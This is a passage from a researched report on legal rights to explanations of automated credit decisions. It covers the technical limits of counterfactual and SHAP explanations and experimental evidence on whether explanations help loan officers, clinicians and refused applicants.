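Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company denies ever automating permanent deactivations. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, saying that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021.

The fine is weak evidence of the penalty for a poor explanation, because the EDPB gives one figure for both breaches and the main one was leaving humans out of the decisions. The Dutch authority's earlier fine against Uber, €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly, is a better guide.

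### Consumer credit since November 2026

Since 20 November 2026, Article 18(8) of the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, which takes effect through national laws, has applied whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. A consumer refused credit can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision. They can also give their point of view and ask for a review. The consumer doesn't have to prove that the decision was fully automated, so these rights apply even when a loan officer properly considers a score, which may take the refusal outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

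The duty to explain the decision falls on the lender, which may know very little about a score it bought. Until the AI Act's postponed duties on providers take effect, the lender may have to rely on its contract with the supplier for information about the score.

The Directive may also displace Article 86 of the AI Act, which applies only where no other EU law provides an equivalent right. Górski concludes that Article 86 therefore doesn't apply to credit scoring. This is probably right for most consumer loans, but too broad as a general rule. The Directive doesn't cover mortgages, business loans or most loans above €100,000. Article 86 also covers the main elements of the decision, which may include reasons other than creditworthiness, such as a bank's policy against lending for a particular purpose.

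### Reason codes in the United States

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the specific principal reasons or that they have a right to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary on the rule says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

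Lenders developed a simple way of doing this with scorecards, which add up points for each fact about an applicant. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average and picks the factors with the largest shortfalls. The commentary accepts the average for either all applicants or those who only just passed. Each factor has a reason code, which stands for a phrase that the software prints in the letter. Here is an invented example with a pass mark of 200.

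| Factor | Applicant | Average, just passed | Difference | Average, all applicants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 35 | 60 | −25 | 55 | −20 |
| Debt relative to income | 30 | 50 | −20 | 55 | −25 |
| Years in current job | 40 | 45 | −5 | 45 | −5 |
| Length of credit history | 55 | 50 | +5 | 60 | −5 |
| Total | 160 | 205 | −45 | 215 | −55 |

The letter would cite payment record and debt under either method, but the two methods rank them differently. So even with a fully readable model, the "main reason" depends partly on whom the lender compares the applicant with. Either method works only because each factor has its own points. If a model's factors interact, they have no separate points, so the lender has to estimate each factor's contribution.

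In guidance issued in 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the rule, said that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender can't give specific and accurate reasons, and may not just tick the closest item on a sample form. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents, including these two, which were the clearest official statement that lenders can't use a model's opacity as a defence. The statute and Regulation B still require specific reasons, and applicants can still sue.

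American applicants get less detail than the German court demands. A lender's letter can cite "length of residence" without saying how it counted against the applicant. But applicants don't have to prove that a machine made the decision, and the lender normally has to respond within 30 days. In CK's case, the CJEU ruled more than five years after she won her order in Austria.

### Explanation or justification?

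*Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer federation BEUC, argues that explainability requirements should target end users. People who don't know how a company reached a decision can't spot errors or discrimination, so a right to complain is of little use to them. BEUC therefore wants companies to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse. If an explanation suggests a breach, the consumer could take it to the regulator. BEUC also expects this scrutiny to deter companies from using unfair criteria.

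The cases partly support this. CK was in a good position to notice that a refusal didn't fit with a very good score. The Uber investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers, and Sterling reports that a digital-rights group had helped drivers seek data about the decisions affecting them. But even with an association supporting them, those drivers waited about six years for the fine.

BEUC is less convincing when it expects explanations to reveal biased data or poor validation. A single applicant's explanation contains almost no evidence about either, and the German court has excluded a model's soundness from the GDPR right. BEUC's proposal works better if the complaint only has to raise a suspicion, which a regulator with access to the technical file can then investigate.

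Górski accepts that the refused applicant deserves an answer but thinks technical explanations are the wrong kind, calling them a "regulatory fiction". Górski distinguishes how someone reaches a decision from how they justify it. We expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument connecting them, not a description of their brain activity. A judge who relies on an expert can't just report that the expert decided. Likewise, a bank that buys a score should set out the facts of the case, the legal and contractual rules, and why they support refusal.

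Some of this criticism is about sending people formulas, which the CJEU has already rejected as a way to comply. The comparison with judges is also weaker than it looks. An appeal court can test a judge's reasons against the law, but lenders are mostly free to refuse credit, so there may be little law to test a refusal against. A justification can also be reasonable without being the actual reason for the decision. A bank could cite an applicant's debts, correctly and in line with its policy, when the score had fallen because of their postcode.

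Górski is right, though, that a true technical account can leave out what matters most. One of the paper's examples is an explanation that an applicant's age of 55 contributed 40% towards a rejection. The figure doesn't help the applicant qualify next time or show whether the lender was entitled to consider age at all. The applicant needs a legal argument for that, but without the figure they wouldn't know there was a reason to make one.

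The applicant needs to know which factors actually affected the score and why the lender used them. The Consumer Credit Directive gives the second requirement some legal support, because it limits assessments to relevant, accurate and proportionate information about a person's finances. Górski suggests that language models could eventually draft the justifications, but warns that they sometimes present false information as fact. A model with the applicant's file and the lender's policy could probably write a persuasive case for almost any refusal, including a mistaken one, so the lender would still need a reliable way to identify what affected the score.

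## How are explanations of single decisions computed, and can they be trusted?

A lender with an opaque model usually works out the reasons for a refusal afterwards, by changing the inputs and seeing how the output changes. It can produce a counterfactual explanation, which states a change in the applicant's data that would have reversed the decision, or a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the score. Even an accurate explanation of either kind can lead the applicant to false conclusions. If the model is complex, a correct explanation of one decision may leave the applicant uncertain how the model would treat them next year.

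### Counterfactual explanations

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who had denied that the GDPR contained a right to explanation, proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017 with Chris Russell. A bank can provide one without opening the model, by searching for an altered application that passes. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, write the search as:

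minimise ‖δ‖ subject to c(x₀ + δ) ≠ c(x₀)

Here x₀ is the applicant's data, δ is a change to those data, ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and c is the decision to approve or refuse. In practice the bank would do roughly the following:

1. Decide which inputs the program may change and how to measure the size of a change.
2. Generate altered versions of the application and run each one through the model.
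3. Keep the versions that the model approves and pick the one closest to the original.
4. Turn the difference between the two into a sentence for the letter.

In the first step, somebody has to judge whether an extra $10,000 in the bank is a smaller change than an extra two years in a job, because the two have no common unit. Two banks with identical models could therefore give the same applicant different advice. In the third step, the software usually can't try every possible change, so it uses shortcuts to find an approved case that is fairly close but not guaranteed to be the closest.

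*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from largely the same group, gives an example of what an applicant might do with the result. A bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old woman with an income of $50,000 and an account balance of $4,000, and advises her to raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to increase her income to $55,000 and save $5,000 a year, so that she can reapply at 34 with the extra $10,000.

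Her plan relies on assumptions that aren't in the letter. She naturally assumes that a balance higher than the one in the letter, such as $15,000, would also get her the loan, but the search doesn't guarantee this. A random forest, for example, combines the outputs of many decision trees, each of which splits applicants at exact values learned from past loans. If a few past borrowers with balances just above $15,000 defaulted, enough trees might split there for the forest to approve her at $14,000 and refuse her at $15,500.

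She also assumes that the advice will still hold when other things in her life change. The bank calculated it for a 32-year-old earning $50,000. By the time she has saved the money, she will be 34 and earning $55,000, and a complex model might reject her even with the same balance.

She may also assume that similar people get similar advice. Suppose the bank also refuses a colleague aged 33 with a balance of $4,500, but tells him to earn more and doesn't mention savings. Both letters could be correct, but it would then be hard to believe that "your balance is too low" describes anything like a lending policy.

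Günther and colleagues found this kind of behaviour in a forest of only 20 trees, which they trained on Californian survey data to predict whether people had high incomes. Increasing a person's weekly working hours slightly beyond the number in the counterfactual turned the favourable prediction back into an unfavourable one. A single decision tree trained on the same data behaved as the applicant would expect. She can't tell from the letter which sort of model the bank has. (Even with a well-behaved model, the bank may refit it before she reapplies.)

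This matters legally because the CJEU has suggested that telling people how different data would have changed the result could be enough of an explanation. *An Uninterpretable Right* argues more broadly that legal rights to an explanation are reassuring but misleading, because legal reasoning and machine reasoning differ so deeply. A counterfactual such as "You would have passed with $14,000" doesn't explain why the bank wants $14,000. But an applicant who only wants the loan may not care, provided that $14,000 really is enough.

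### Feature attributions: LIME and SHAP

Feature attributions describe how much each input contributed to the score. LIME, a method published in 2016, generates random variations of the application, collects the model's scores for them, and fits a simple weighted formula to those scores, counting the variations most like the original most heavily. The weights in that formula are the explanation. They depend on which variations LIME happened to generate and on how similar to the original a variation must be to count.

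SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, is more principled. It adapts a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. The inputs are the players, and the payoff is the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. What an input adds depends on which other inputs the program has already taken into account, so SHAP averages over every order in which it could add them:

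Φⱼ = Σ [ |J|! × (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J) ]

Φⱼ is the attribution for input j, and d is the number of inputs. The sum runs over every group J of inputs that excludes j. The term v(J) is the average score when the program keeps the applicant's values for the inputs in J and fills in the rest from other people's data. The right-hand bracket is what j adds to the group's average score, and the left-hand bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the group J comes before j. With 20 inputs, the sum covers over half a million groups, so software often approximates it.

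An example with two inputs is easier to follow. Suppose a bank scores people on income and balance, each of which is either high or low. We want to explain the score of an applicant with high values for both by comparing her with a reference person who has low values for both. (Real calculations use many reference people.) A high income alone adds 10 points, a high balance alone adds 20, and both together add 50. With two inputs, each order gets a weight of one half:

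income: ½ × (10 − 0) + ½ × (50 − 20) = 20

balance: ½ × (20 − 0) + ½ × (50 − 10) = 30

The attributions add up to 50, as they should. But income adds 10 points alone and 30 when the balance is high, so its attribution of 20 matches neither effect. In a purely additive model, by contrast, a high income always adds 20 points and a high balance always adds 30.

| | Model with interaction | Additive model |
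|---|---|---|
| Both low | 0 | 0 |
| Only income high | 10 | 20 |
| Only balance high | 20 | 30 |
| Both high | 50 | 50 |
| SHAP attribution for income | 20 | 20 |
| SHAP attribution for balance | 30 | 30 |

SHAP gives the applicant the same explanation under both models. Suppose the reference person sees this explanation and asks what would happen if only their income rose. They would gain 20 points under the additive model but only 10 under the other. If they need 15 more points to pass, acting on the explanation would get them approved at the bank using the additive model but not at the other bank.

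This also happens with trained models. Günther and colleagues built several models that predict heart disease and calculated SHAP values for particular patients and their 50 nearest neighbours. For one patient, the attributions for age rose with age across the neighbours, so a doctor would naturally conclude that the predicted risk would be higher if the patient were older. But when the researchers changed only the patient's age, the prediction fell. Changing one input can change the attributions for all the others (such as chest pain during exercise), and a plot for age alone doesn't show this. With a different model, the attributions for age were positive for some neighbours and negative for others, though some of them were almost exactly the same age.

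### When an explanation is informative

Günther and colleagues argue that these are not isolated oddities, and prove theorems about which explanations can support any reliable conclusion about other cases. An earlier version of the paper appeared in 2025.

Their definition starts with what the recipient already knows. Let F be the set of all models that the bank might be using, as far as the applicant can tell. The refusal itself rules some of these out. Call the rest F_predict:

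F_predict = the models in F that give this applicant the same output

F_explain = the models in F_predict for which the same explanation is also correct

An explanation is informative if it narrows down what the model could predict about other people. More exactly, there must be a positive probability that, on a random sample of n other cases, the models in F_explain can produce fewer combinations of outputs than the models in F_predict. Otherwise the applicant has learned nothing about those cases that she couldn't have worked out from the refusal.

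Suppose she knows that the bank uses a simple weighted sum, like the earlier credit formula. If the bank tells her the score and the slope for each input (how fast the score changes as that input changes), she can work out the entire formula. Now suppose the formula may also contain wiggles too small to matter to anybody's score. The slope at her exact data could then be almost anything, because it might come from a wiggle, and she can no longer use it to work out what the model does elsewhere.

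The paper proves results of this kind for several popular methods. In the table below, an anchor is a rule, such as "balance below $5,000 and income below $60,000", together with the share of people fitting the rule who get the same decision.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the recipient knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes (LIME is a variant) | any smooth function, even one with limited slopes | the slopes are limited and can't change quickly |
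| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth, or a sum of such trees with one for each input | the model is a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | a tree of any depth | the model is a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | the model is a tree, of any depth |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the closest | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the model is a tree of limited depth |
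| Counterfactual, guaranteed the closest | – | the model is a tree of any depth, or a continuous function |

A counterfactual alone rules out no set of decisions about any finite list of other applicants, because a flexible enough model can match all of those decisions and also approve the case described in the bank's letter. If the counterfactual were guaranteed to be the closest one, it would show that the model refuses everyone nearer to the applicant than the case described. As noted above, the software doesn't provide this guarantee.

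SHAP does no better, even though it averages over many people. The applicant's attributions depend only on the model's overall average and its outputs for cases that share at least one exact value with her. A deep tree can isolate everybody else in tiny regions that contain no such cases, and give them any score without changing her attributions. The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations (for anchors, only when the rules don't overlap), so an applicant couldn't reliably reconstruct the model by comparing letters with other applicants.

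If a model is additive, meaning it is a sum of separate functions of each input, SHAP recovers exactly what each input contributed. That is about as well as an attribution can do, but SHAP is still uninformative under the theorem when those functions can be arbitrarily complicated, because an applicant who learns what an income of $50,000 contributed learns nothing about what $50,001 would contribute.

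The theorems treat every model in F as possible, including some that no bank would ever end up with. "Uninformative" means that the applicant can't be certain of anything further, not that the advice is usually wrong. I would guess most lenders that approve a person at $14,000 would also approve them at $14,500. Günther and colleagues accept that these methods are useful for exploring data and finding bugs, and they leave arguments from high probability to future work. But they argue that the applicant can't assume the model is well behaved. This is convincing for a duty owed to somebody who has no access to the model, and less so for a developer, who can run more tests.

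The positive results are also weaker than they sound. For a tree with at most K levels, the proof involves more than 2ᴷ other cases, which is over a million for 20 levels. An explanation could pass the test and still be useless in practice, which is why the paper presents informativeness as necessary but not sufficient. The theorems apply to tabular data such as loan applications, not to text, so they don't show whether similar explanations of a large language model's output would be informative.

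### Manipulation and disagreement

According to Günther and colleagues, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 how a malicious provider could fool both LIME and SHAP, and in 2021 that providers could also manipulate counterfactuals. In work first circulated in 2022, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found that different methods often give widely different explanations.

Providers can manipulate SHAP by exploiting how it fills in missing inputs. Suppose a bank records both monthly and annual income. SHAP mixes the applicant's values with other people's, so it runs the model on somebody who earns $5,000 a month and $20,000 a year. No such person will ever apply, so a dishonest provider can change the model's output for impossible people until the attributions look harmless, without changing any real decisions. Günther and colleagues prove that this works in a simple case where two inputs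 are always equal.

Several models can be about equally accurate but have different explanations, so a provider could keep training models until it found one with explanations it liked, without tampering with any of them. Rahul Sharma and colleagues called this danger "X hacking" in 2024. The same year, Robi Bhattacharjee and Ulrike von Luxburg showed that such explanations are hard to audit afterwards.

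The choice of method therefore matters legally. Bordt and colleagues argued in 2022 that post-hoc explanations fail to serve their purpose in many legal contexts, where the parties have opposing interests. A bank that expects a discrimination claim has a reason to prefer the method that assigns little importance to the applicant's postcode. If the law only requires "an explanation", the bank may be free to choose that method.

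Some researchers have since tried to make counterfactuals more robust. Others have given up on explaining opaque models. Cynthia Rudin, for example, urged the use of interpretable models for high-stakes decisions in 2019. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed et al., 2026), a position paper with 49 authors, proposes that domain experts test and certify a system's outputs instead. Its main argument against post-hoc methods is that if a simpler model reproduced the original faithfully, we could read the simpler one, and the original would no longer be opaque. The paper concludes that either the explanation is unfaithful or nobody knows whether it is faithful.

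The dilemma is a fair criticism of LIME, which replaces the model with a simple formula, but it is less persuasive against counterfactuals. "You would have passed with $14,000" describes one case rather than the whole model, and the bank can check it by running that case. But even when such a statement is true, it supports few conclusions, which is the problem Günther and colleagues identify. They attribute the earlier failures to asking for local explanations of arbitrarily complex models, not to badly designed algorithms. If they are right, a better algorithm won't fix this unless it also supplies information about how the model behaves on similar cases.

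### Why another paper rates SHAP highly

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, are much more favourable. They score ten methods against the AI Act's duties, and SHAP scores highest overall for Article 86, for Articles 13 and 14, and for Article 11 with Annex IV.

They chose the methods that at least ten of 30 recent surveys cited. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as whether its explanations include only inputs that influenced the output, whether similar cases get similar explanations, and whether the explanations are short. ChatGPT-4o produced the initial estimates, which they reviewed against the literature and changed in every case. The final scores are therefore their own judgements, and they did no new experiments on the methods.

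A legal expert among the authors decided which properties each article requires. Mandatory properties have a weight of 1, preferable ones 0.75 and partial ones 0.5. The calculation for SHAP under Article 86 is as follows:

- **Faithfulness:** SHAP gets 5 out of 5 for leaving out irrelevant inputs and 5 for including the relevant ones, which makes 1.0.
- **Robustness:** It gets 4 for stability and 4 for resisting manipulation, which makes 0.8.
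- **Complexity:** It gets 3 for brevity, which makes 0.6.

The average is 0.80. By the same formula, Anchors come next with 0.68, DiCE (a common program for finding counterfactuals) scores 0.67, and LIME scores 0.40. DiCE loses points mainly because repeated runs can return different counterfactuals for the same person.

Sovrano and colleagues moved the legal weights up and down by as much as 0.2, and the ranking held. But they didn't vary the 1-to-5 scores, which are more questionable. SHAP's 4 for resisting manipulation is hard to reconcile with the finding that a provider can fool it, especially as LIME gets a 1. Its 4 for stability is also doubtful, because they define stability as similar cases getting similar explanations but justify the score by saying that attributions are usually stable "for a fixed model and input". Getting the same answer twice for one applicant is much easier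 than getting similar answers for similar applicants, and SHAP failed to do the latter for some of the heart patients. If both scores were 2, SHAP would drop to 0.67 and Anchors would narrowly overtake it.

Most of the disagreement, though, comes from the two papers measuring different things. SHAP's top scores are for faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did. Exact SHAP values are correct by definition, but only as the quantities the Shapley formula defines. Günther and colleagues ask what a recipient can conclude about other cases. They note that an explanation that only repeats the model's output is perfectly faithful but useless. The scores also rate each method regardless of the model it explains, while the theorems' conclusions depend entirely on the type of model.

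The two verdicts are therefore compatible, and which matters more depends on what the applicant wants. If she suspects that the bank used the wrong balance, a faithful attribution showing that the balance lowered her score most gives her good reason to check the figure. If she wants to know how much to save, she needs to draw a conclusion about a future case, and a faithful attribution isn't enough for that. Article 86 doesn't specify which of these uses its "clear and meaningful explanations" have to support. A high compliance score is therefore weak evidence that a court would be satisfied, and Sovrano and colleagues warn that the scores don't prove compliance.

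*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) derives requirements for explanations from data protection law, product liability law and the duties of company managers. It concludes that each field needs explanations with different properties and that current methods don't fully satisfy these requirements, particularly on correctness and on estimates of how confident one can be in the explanation. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber published a systematic review of the "law-XAI translation gap" in 2026.

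*The explanation dialogues* (2025) used a questionnaire and follow-up interviews to gather legal scholars' views on explanation methods in a credit case under the GDPR. The study found shortcomings in how understandable the explanations were, what information they contained, and whether people could use them to exercise their rights. Some scholars were sceptical and others fairly optimistic. They also raised the conflict of interest between the company giving the explanation and the person receiving it, which a faithfulness score doesn't measure.

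### Explanation cards

If the main problem is that the applicant doesn't know how the model behaves in cases similar to hers, the bank could tell her. Günther and colleagues propose doing this with an explanation card, which accompanies the usual explanation and states plainly which conclusions are safe to draw from it and which are not.

Their loan example uses a decision tree trained on the South German Credit data, a set of old loans in Deutschmarks. The card advises a refused applicant to open a savings account and put 100 DM in it. It then adds that:

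- the advice holds as long as the savings stay above 100 DM and the applicant doesn't open a checking account
- housing and other loans make no difference
- a change of job or in the number of dependants could lead to another refusal
- similar applicants under 26.5 years old, with no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings, get the same refusal and the same advice.

An ordinary counterfactual would have contained only the advice to save 100 DM. An applicant who followed it might well open a checking account along with the savings account, and could then be refused again despite doing what the bank suggested. The card also suggests that the tree treats applicants above and below age 26.5 differently. This is incidental to the card's purpose, but an applicant who suspects age discrimination would probably find it the most interesting line.

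With a single decision tree, the provider can read all this off the model. Each end point of the tree corresponds to a box of cases, such as "savings above 100 DM and no checking account", and everybody in the box gets the same decision. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with such a box around it is informative, even when the model could be any continuous function. A guarantee that more savings are always enough when everything else stays exactly the same does not alone make the counterfactual informative. The box may still satisfy the theorem but be too small for the applicant to do much with the advice, though the card would at least show how small it is.

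Cards for SHAP are more technical. The example for doctors plots each input's attributions for the patient's 50 nearest neighbours, with two dotted lines showing the largest and smallest changes in prediction when that input varies. If the lines are close together, the doctor can treat the plot as a rough guide to how the prediction would change. If they are far apart, as they were for the patient whose age plot was so misleading, the card includes a warning against reading it that way. A loan officer could learn to use such a card, but an applicant probably couldn't.

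The provider's main extra work is analysing the model's behaviour around every case it explains. This is quick for a single decision tree but harder for a forest, where no single end point determines the decision. Software can fill in the text from templates, but someone has to design a separate card for each explanation method and each use. Günther and colleagues give no cost figures. The cards may also hurt the provider's business, because they reveal more about where the model's decisions change, and a company might object that competitors or dishonest applicants could exploit this.

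A bank that buys its scores from a software company may be unable to do the analysis itself. The paper suggests that the company could supply cards as part of the information it must give the bank under Article 13, and that the bank could use them to write the explanation it must give the applicant under Article 86. This division is sensible, but neither article mentions cards or requires a region of stability, and a company with an erratic model has a strong incentive not to disclose one voluntarily.

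Nobody has yet tested whether the cards prevent misreadings. The German card contains several conditions, and some applicants may remember only the 100 DM. The cards have a clearer advantage for regulators. An auditor with access to the model can test the claim "everyone in this range with more than 100 DM passes" on a few thousand invented applicants, whereas "your balance was too low" is so vague that there is little to check.

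## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

Explanations help people who work with AI systems only slightly on average, and much of the gain seems to come from people agreeing with the system more often. Researchers know less about how explanations affect people who were refused something with a system's help. In the largest experiment on loan decisions, extra detail about a model's logic made people worse at spotting bad refusals.

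### Operators: better decisions or more agreement?

A loan officer can make a mistake by following an incorrect score or overruling a correct one. The first mistake is over-reliance, which *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, defines mainly as accepting a system's output when it is incorrect. An explanation that helped the officer tell correct scores from incorrect ones would reduce both mistakes. An explanation that only made the system more convincing would lead the officer to overrule fewer correct scores but follow more incorrect ones.

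Two studies from 2021 already showed signs of this second pattern. In one, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people predict flat prices with a model's help, and found that seeing how the model worked could make them less likely to notice its large errors. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), attribute this to people concentrating on the model's reasoning and neglecting the case itself. In the other 2021 study, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong.

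In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a trial with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI they were right 73.0% of the time. A normal model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them.

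The explanations may have helped clinicians a little when the model was biased, but the difference could easily be chance. Even if they helped by about 7 points, the top of the plausible range, clinicians would still have done worse than with no AI. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed that the model was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density. Clinicians therefore had good reason to ignore the model, but they often followed it.

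*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled the results of 27 articles on classification tasks. Among 7,706 participants, those who received AI advice with explanations outperformed those who received the advice alone by 0.09 standard deviations. With the spread of scores that Mishra and colleagues observed, this would be about one percentage point. The effect was smaller in the best-conducted studies (0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero) and larger in those with a high risk of bias (0.28). It was −0.02 for counterfactuals and 0.11 for feature attributions, but the differences between types of explanation could be due to chance. People who received AI advice with explanations outperformed people who had no help by 0.52 standard deviations, so most of the benefit probably comes from the advice.

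An average gain in accuracy doesn't show whether people caught more of the system's errors. Mishra and colleagues measured this separately. They tested 240 people in Germany and Austria who had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars. The participants judged the asking prices of 16 cars, with AI advice that was right three-quarters of the time.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
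| Followed correct advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overruled wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| Decided correctly overall | 62.5% | 65.4% |

The fall in the second row was not statistically significant, but there is no sign that explanations helped people catch errors. Accuracy rose because people agreed more often with an AI that was usually right. Someone who always followed the AI's advice without looking at the cars would have been right 75% of the time, more often than the average for any group.

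Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants the AI's separate assessments of the photographs and the technical specifications. When the two agreed, participants overruled 25.0% of wrong advice, compared with 37.5% when they saw just the combined assessment. The researchers had arranged the cases so that agreement did not indicate whether the advice was right. Showing the separate assessments made no difference when they disagreed. A loan officer might similarly be reassured to see that an applicant's income and payment history both "support" a refusal, even if the same faulty model assessed both.

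These participants weren't professional car dealers. Professionals might use explanations better, and the most favourable recent result comes from doctors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Some had no AI, and the others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis.

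Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors, but their more detailed results give this only limited support. GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases against 75%), so radiologists who saw the reasoning had better advice as well as more explanation. On cases where the format made no difference to whether the model was right, they scored 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% with the plain diagnosis, a difference that was not significant. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists adopted the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with the reasoning and 30.6% without it. With the list of five, they adopted the wrong first choice 80.0% of the time.

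Spitzer and colleagues point out that restricting the cases like this also removes those where the AI's advice made the most difference. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a separate analysis that adjusted for whether the model was right, so the reasoning may have helped, though probably by less than 7 points.

In another study, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans alone, then with an AI's prediction, and then with highlighting that showed what had influenced the prediction. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the highlighting. The increase with the highlighting was not significant.

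### Why people follow wrong advice

One reason is the effort of checking. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that explanations stop people from blindly accepting wrong suggestions only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. A loan officer who reads "Payment history counted most" has to reopen the credit file to find anything to check, while "Two missed payments, in March and April" can be checked in a minute. Most feature attributions resemble the first explanation, in that they describe the model and add no evidence about the applicant.

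Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but rose when they saw the explanation. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier work in which even explanations with no useful content increased trust.

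In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model also made people rely more on an AI's predictions. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, so accuracy didn't improve. Persuasive explanations also made people slower to decide.

Whom people see as responsible for a decision may also affect whether explanations help. *Unveiling the Hidden Layer* found that explanations directly reduced one kind of bad decision but also encouraged over-reliance, because they increased people's trust in the AI's competence and led them to see it as more responsible for the outcome. A review of 57 studies, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, notes that some clinicians relied too much on AI when the explanations seemed highly reassuring or time was short. A loan officer with a long queue and a neat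 chart beside each score works under similar conditions.

### Designs that did better

Some explanations have improved professional decisions. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* tested explanations resembling dermatologists' own on 76 dermatologists. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages of melanomas and of harmless moles they identified correctly, was 79.9% with AI predictions alone and 82.7% when explanations were added. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. A bank could try something similar by having loan officers help write explanations in the terms they already use to assess applicants.

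Choosing what to show may also help. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), highlighting the parts of an explanation that matched the user's own reasons reduced over-reliance. This seems sensible when the officer's reasons are good, but it could make matters worse when the officer and the system share a mistake.

Another approach is to make it harder to accept advice without thinking. A bank could require officers to record a provisional decision before they see the score. Mishra and colleagues report that such measures, known as cognitive forcing, reduce over-reliance but require more effort. They don't depend on explaining the model, so a bank might improve oversight more by changing when officers see the score than by buying a better explanation tool.

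If the system is better than the officer, more agreement with it means better decisions. This is a good argument for using explanations to improve average accuracy, but a much weaker defence of human oversight, because the AI Act requires systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can notice their own over-reliance. If the officer's job is to catch bad scores, an explanation that leads the officer to approve more of them makes oversight worse, even if total accuracy goes up.

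The experiments are also short. Participants who judge 16 cars don't have the chance to gradually discover where the system goes wrong, as a loan officer might after seeing explanations for thousands of loans and later learning which borrowers defaulted. Haag also excluded studies that gave explanations only after a task, to help people with later tasks.

### Refused applicants: spotting a bad decision

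*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note published by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), provides the best evidence for the running example. The researchers asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine they were applying for credit, judge five algorithm-assisted decisions, and accept or challenge each one. Participants earned money for correct answers.

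Each person received one of four explanations. The first gave an overview of all the data available to the algorithm, with the source of each item and the average for past applicants, but left out how the algorithm used the data. The second listed only the factors the algorithm considered, with their importance and direction. The third combined features of both, and the fourth added the exact decision rule. The table shows how many people judged each decision correctly for three of these explanations.

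| Decision | Data overview | Data and factors | Data, factors and rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 96% | 97% | 97% |
| Correct refusal | 94% | 93% | 93% |
| Refusal based on wrong data | 92% | 95% | 93% |
| Refusal relying too much on one factor | 77% | 71% | 59% |
| Refusal ignoring relevant factors | 51% | 36% | 31% |
| Average | 82% | 78% | 75% |

People who saw the factors without the rest of the data scored an average of 3 points lower than those who saw the data overview. More information about the algorithm's logic therefore reduced accuracy overall, though it slightly helped people notice wrong data.

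In the fourth case, the algorithm refused someone who had an income of £180,000 and was using only 11% of their available credit, purely because of a past debt collection account. Adding the rule to the explanation cut the share of people who challenged this refusal from 71% to 59%. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the rule checked whether the algorithm had followed it and stopped asking whether it was a good rule. This is only a hypothesis, but the fall is large and only the rule differed between the two groups.

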